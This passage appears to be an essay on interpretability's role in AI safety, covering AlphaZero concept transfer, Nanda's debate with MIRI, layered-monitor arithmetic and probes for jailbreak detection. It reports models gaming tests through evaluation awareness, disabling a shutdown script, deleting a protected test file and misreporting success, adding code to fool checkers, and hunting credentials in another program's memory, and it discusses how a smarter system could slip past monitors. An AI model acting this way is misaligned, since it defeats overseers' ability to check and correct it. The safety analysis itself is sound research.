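Some information affects Claude's output without passing through the representations the researchers changed. When they swapped Claude's internal representation of Spanish for French while it answered questions about a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

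An activation verbaliser is less restricted because it writes whole passages, and people often explain an unfamiliar concept in several sentences. Errors in the rebuilt activation also suggest that the passages missed something, but they don't show whether the missing part was an alien concept or unimportant detail.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess champions

Researchers can teach a concept through examples instead of words. They have tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's activations, although it was trained without any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that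 human players didn't have.

AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse line, z⁻. They then looked for a direction v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible. A direction that is consistently higher along the better line might represent the idea behind the plan. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

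Many of these directions represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from example positions and apply it to new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both steps.

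Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

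In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, drawing a Black pawn forward to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Schut and colleagues can explain these moves, but they say it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with another based on the same concept. Even so, the grandmaster who studied that concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

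This is good evidence that people can learn something from a superhuman system's activations before anyone has a name for it. It also fits Olah's guess about AlphaGo Zero, since some of the world's best players put considerable effort into learning the concepts and still missed about half the puzzles. But the study was small, and no grandmaster practised on ordinary puzzles for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The filters also selected concepts that another network could learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

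Chess makes the problem easier because the rules are fixed, AlphaZero's search supplies better and worse lines to compare, and researchers can check whether a player has learned a concept by looking at the player's next move. If a superintelligence had a new concept for influencing people, researchers might not know which examples illustrated it or what a correct answer looked like. Mathematics would be a broader test that keeps some of chess's advantages. Researchers could teach mathematicians a concept found inside a model, and a proof checker could confirm whether they had used it to prove something new.

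## Nanda's reply: unreliable against superintelligence, useful before it

Neel Nanda came to the field hoping to understand whole networks. He had heard that they were inscrutable, but Olah's work on image models suggested otherwise. Nanda himself worked out how the small network mentioned earlier used Fourier transforms for modular addition. He thought full understanding was a long shot worth trying. By July 2025, when he spoke to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he thought the attempt had fallen short. He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a medium one. Rob Wiblin, the host, summed up the new hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps.

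Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more ambitious. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) he called for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might hold a billion concepts, which would put the share found at about 3%.

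In May 2025 Nanda replied, in a personal capacity, to an argument he had once believed. The argument was that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would struggle to fake its own thoughts, so developers need to look inside it. (He acknowledged that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path.) Nanda now thought that interpretability also fell short of the rigour this argument required of other methods. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

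### Why a clean scan proves little

Nanda's first reason is that the tools make errors and miss things. Researchers could allow for the errors if they knew how large they were, but nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses to check a tool's output against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, so the figure doesn't apply to them directly.

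Errors matter most when a search for deception finds nothing. If a tool turns up a deceptive plan, people can investigate it, but otherwise they have to ask how much of the model they understood. Nanda doesn't know whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He thinks models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he can't be sure.

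One proposed solution is to discard the parts of a model that nobody understands and run only the rest. If the stripped-down model still did useful work, a plot in the discarded parts couldn't affect it. Nanda replied that the supposedly understood part could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of its features. He put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something from people this way above 0.1%, which alone would rule out meeting a 99.9% standard.

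Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have equally serious problems. A model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. But Nanda thinks researchers can do a lot with these methods. They can have another model read the model's written reasoning, or edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can also question many copies separately and compare the answers. He expects none of this to be highly reliable against superintelligence, and he doesn't think the problems of interpretability are any easier to solve.

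He makes one large exception for AI systems short of superintelligence, which might do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research before a superintelligence arrives. They could, for instance, inspect every feature in an autoencoder or find a method nobody has thought of. Nanda says he can't reason well about what they would achieve. Amodei's datacenter of geniuses would be such a workforce, so the systems Amodei wants to scan in time might also build the tools for scanning them. Soares's objection to AI assistants applies to these systems too, and Nanda accepts that they would have to be sufficiently aligned or controlled for anyone to use their work.

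### Where Nanda and MIRI part

Nanda is pessimistic that any method can provide reliable safeguards against superintelligence, because it is so hard to work out how a far smarter system might evade them. He sees three options: not building it, getting better methods from automated researchers first, or deploying it without reliable safeguards and "rolling the dice". Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to choose not to build it, and Nanda's pessimism is compatible with that choice. He would probably also agree that interpretability can't meet Soares's three conditions for succeeding more or less alone.

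They disagree about the value of earlier systems. Nanda expects some of these to be powerful enough to be dangerous but still much easier to check than a superintelligence, and he would value a safeguard even if it worked only on them. It might also help with later systems, because developers who are fairly confident that one generation isn't sabotaging them can use it to help check the next. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this might or might not work, but that he didn't think it was "completely doomed".

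Yudkowsky would object that the chain has to hold at the first system able to win. Whether it does depends largely on how closely that system resembles its predecessors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, predicts that if powerful AI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. But Soares's sharp left turn could break the chain there even without a new design.

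### Two checks that each miss 10%

Nanda wants several imperfect layers of defence, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 bad plans and developers check each one in two ways, with a probe on the activations and with a second model that reads the AI's written reasoning. Each check misses 10% of the plans.

The probe misses 100 plans. If the two checks' errors are independent, the reader catches 90 of those, and 10, or 1% of the total, get past both. If the same plans defeat both checks, all 100 get through.

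Errors can be correlated even when the checks have no flaw in common, because some plans are harder to spot by any means. Say 900 of the plans are clumsy, and each check misses 5% of them, while 100 are subtle, and each check misses 55%. Each check still misses 100 plans in total (45 + 55). The number that get past both is now

900 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.55² = 2.25 + 30.25 = 32.5

or about 3%, three times the figure for independent errors.

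That is still much better than one check, and it could be very useful against a weaker system. An AI that couldn't tell its subtle plans from its clumsy ones would probably be caught within a few attempts, and catching it even once would give developers a reason to stop and investigate.

A system that understood the checks would make only subtle plans. Each check would then miss 55%, and the pair would miss about 30%, although neither check had changed. Even the worst case of 10% held only if the AI kept making the same mix of plans that developers had tested the checks on. A superintelligence might find plans that get past both checks every time, and developers would see nothing wrong in their records.

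Probes need little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, so Nanda suggests running one on everything and using a more expensive check only when the probe fires. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but a bad plan that the probe misses never reaches the second check. If each check independently missed 10% of bad plans, the two would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and miss 19%, more than either would miss alone. To avoid this, developers have to make the probe sensitive enough to miss very little, and accept more false alarms for the second check to clear.

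### Sparse autoencoders lose to a simpler tool

Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. They could measure their progress but didn't know how useful it was. So they compared autoencoders with linear probes on a task that people outside the field cared about, detecting whether a user wants something harmful.

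Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They trained the detectors on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others. To make the task harder, they added harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words.

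Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lost relevant information.

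The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful features seemed less likely than a probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The autoencoders did help the researchers find such patterns, including that prompts in one dataset tended to end in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar benefits from simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

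This team's probes may have flagged fewer harmless prompts that sounded harmful than Tsatsos's did because the team had included such prompts in the training data. Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that people had not yet had much opportunity to attack probe-based monitors. The team's experiment shows that a tool can transfer to new inputs on one small model when nobody is trying to defeat it, but a superintelligence would be a different model and might try to defeat the tool.

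### Research with a scoreboard

The team cut back its autoencoder research and, by the end of the year, had changed how it chose projects. It now looks for proxy tasks, which resemble something researchers will need to do later but which they can score on today's models. Google DeepMind says in its summary that it also made the change because most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, in which large models act in complex environments and reason at length. So some tools were already failing to transfer, long before superintelligence.

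The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed how crude the successful method was. It subtracted the activations on a prompt about talking to a real user from those on a prompt about being in a test. He still rated autoencoders highly for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but not for detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

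Sometimes the team didn't need activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, though the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

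Cases like this led Google DeepMind's researchers to a narrower goal than certifying a model as safe. They want to establish whether a model was scheming or confused in a particular incident. This avoids having to prove a negative, and strong evidence of scheming could persuade people to take a warning seriously. But someone has to notice the incident first, and if a superintelligence succeeded at its first serious attempt, nobody would be left to investigate.

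### The case for still seeking full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. People who know why a method works can tell which changes would break it, unlike people who found it by trial and error. Someone who fixed a program by toggling settings similarly has no idea when it will fail again.

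Gao thinks the field has made measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team used models trained from scratch to have few connections. Gao hopes next for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest proposed measures.

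One commenter on the essay argued that no person could keep all the detail of a modern AI in mind, and that an answer about one part is never certain while unexamined structure elsewhere might overturn it. The commenter still thought many of the ambitious projects were more likely than pragmatic ones to apply to very different systems. Another commenter shared Yudkowsky's worry about models that learn to evade detectors, and argued that full understanding might let developers correct a problem at its source.

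*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that if researchers keep only what beats a black-box method on today's tasks, they may drop work that would have produced understanding. This is a fair worry about transfer, because a method's score on a current model doesn't explain why the method works. But the autoencoder results show the opposite danger. The team pursued a plausible route to understanding for months and found out whether it was working only when they scored it on tasks.

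Gao's approach could help more against superintelligence if it succeeds, but it is much further from working on a frontier model. Nanda's team expects work on current models mainly to show which methods are worth trying on later ones, and doesn't claim that most of its findings will carry over.

### Hidden goals and unspoken thoughts

A contest at Anthropic encouraged both Amodei and Nanda. Researchers led by Sam Marks trained a language model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams, only some of which had a sparse autoencoder, to find it. Most of the teams found it, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one team with an autoencoder won so easily that its member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast started work.

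This test was harder than detecting a named concept, because the teams didn't know what the goal was. But only a few teams took part, and they knew there was something to find. The goal was also bound to make sense to people, because people had invented it. Someone auditing a superintelligence wouldn't know whether there was a hidden goal to find, and couldn't count on it making sense to people.

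Anthropic has since used its tools on misbehaviour that nobody planted. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a task in which an early version of the model used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused line to its script, "No_macro_used=True". The model wrote nothing about a grader, but an activation verbaliser described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic did not test whether the thoughts the verbaliser described had caused the behaviour.

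In another task the model deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign of one. Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is plausible, but the example illustrates Nanda's point about ground truth, because researchers have to judge which tool to trust when two tools give conflicting results.

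The same problem affects measurements of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions, the verbaliser's output suggested it in only about 0.3% of turns, so the tool wasn't flagging awareness indiscriminately. But a probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Developers want the errors of layered checks to be unrelated, but weak agreement between the readings themselves suggests that at least one of the tools is often wrong.

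When researchers suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. This is mildly reassuring about that model, although the steering may not have removed all of the awareness. The same result would be less reassuring for a stronger model. Claude could already report many of the concepts that researchers injected in the Jacobian lens experiments, so a superintelligence might notice the steering and take it as further evidence that it was being tested.

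Steering a feature can also have effects that its label alone would not predict. In one session an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed and searched another program's memory for them, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When researchers suppressed the feature, the model never considered the memory search and continued by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also made the search rarer, but because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common and stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic attributes these effects to the feature representing both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong.

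The effects of individual features also often changed during the later stages of training, so what researchers learn about a feature can become outdated while the same model is still being developed. Anthropic can repeat the experiments on each version, as it did here, but on a superintelligence, an experiment that revealed an unexpected effect could itself be dangerous.

Anthropic's verbaliser was an earlier version of Mythos Preview. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* criticises a similar dependence in the assessment of another Claude model, where most of the evaluators came from the same model family and might agree because they shared assumptions. Such dependence would move the result in the earlier example from 1% towards 10%.

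Later models show the same pattern. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Detecting this awareness had not removed the behaviour. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Ideally, the scan Amodei wanted by 2027 would have revealed the risk before those incidents occurred.
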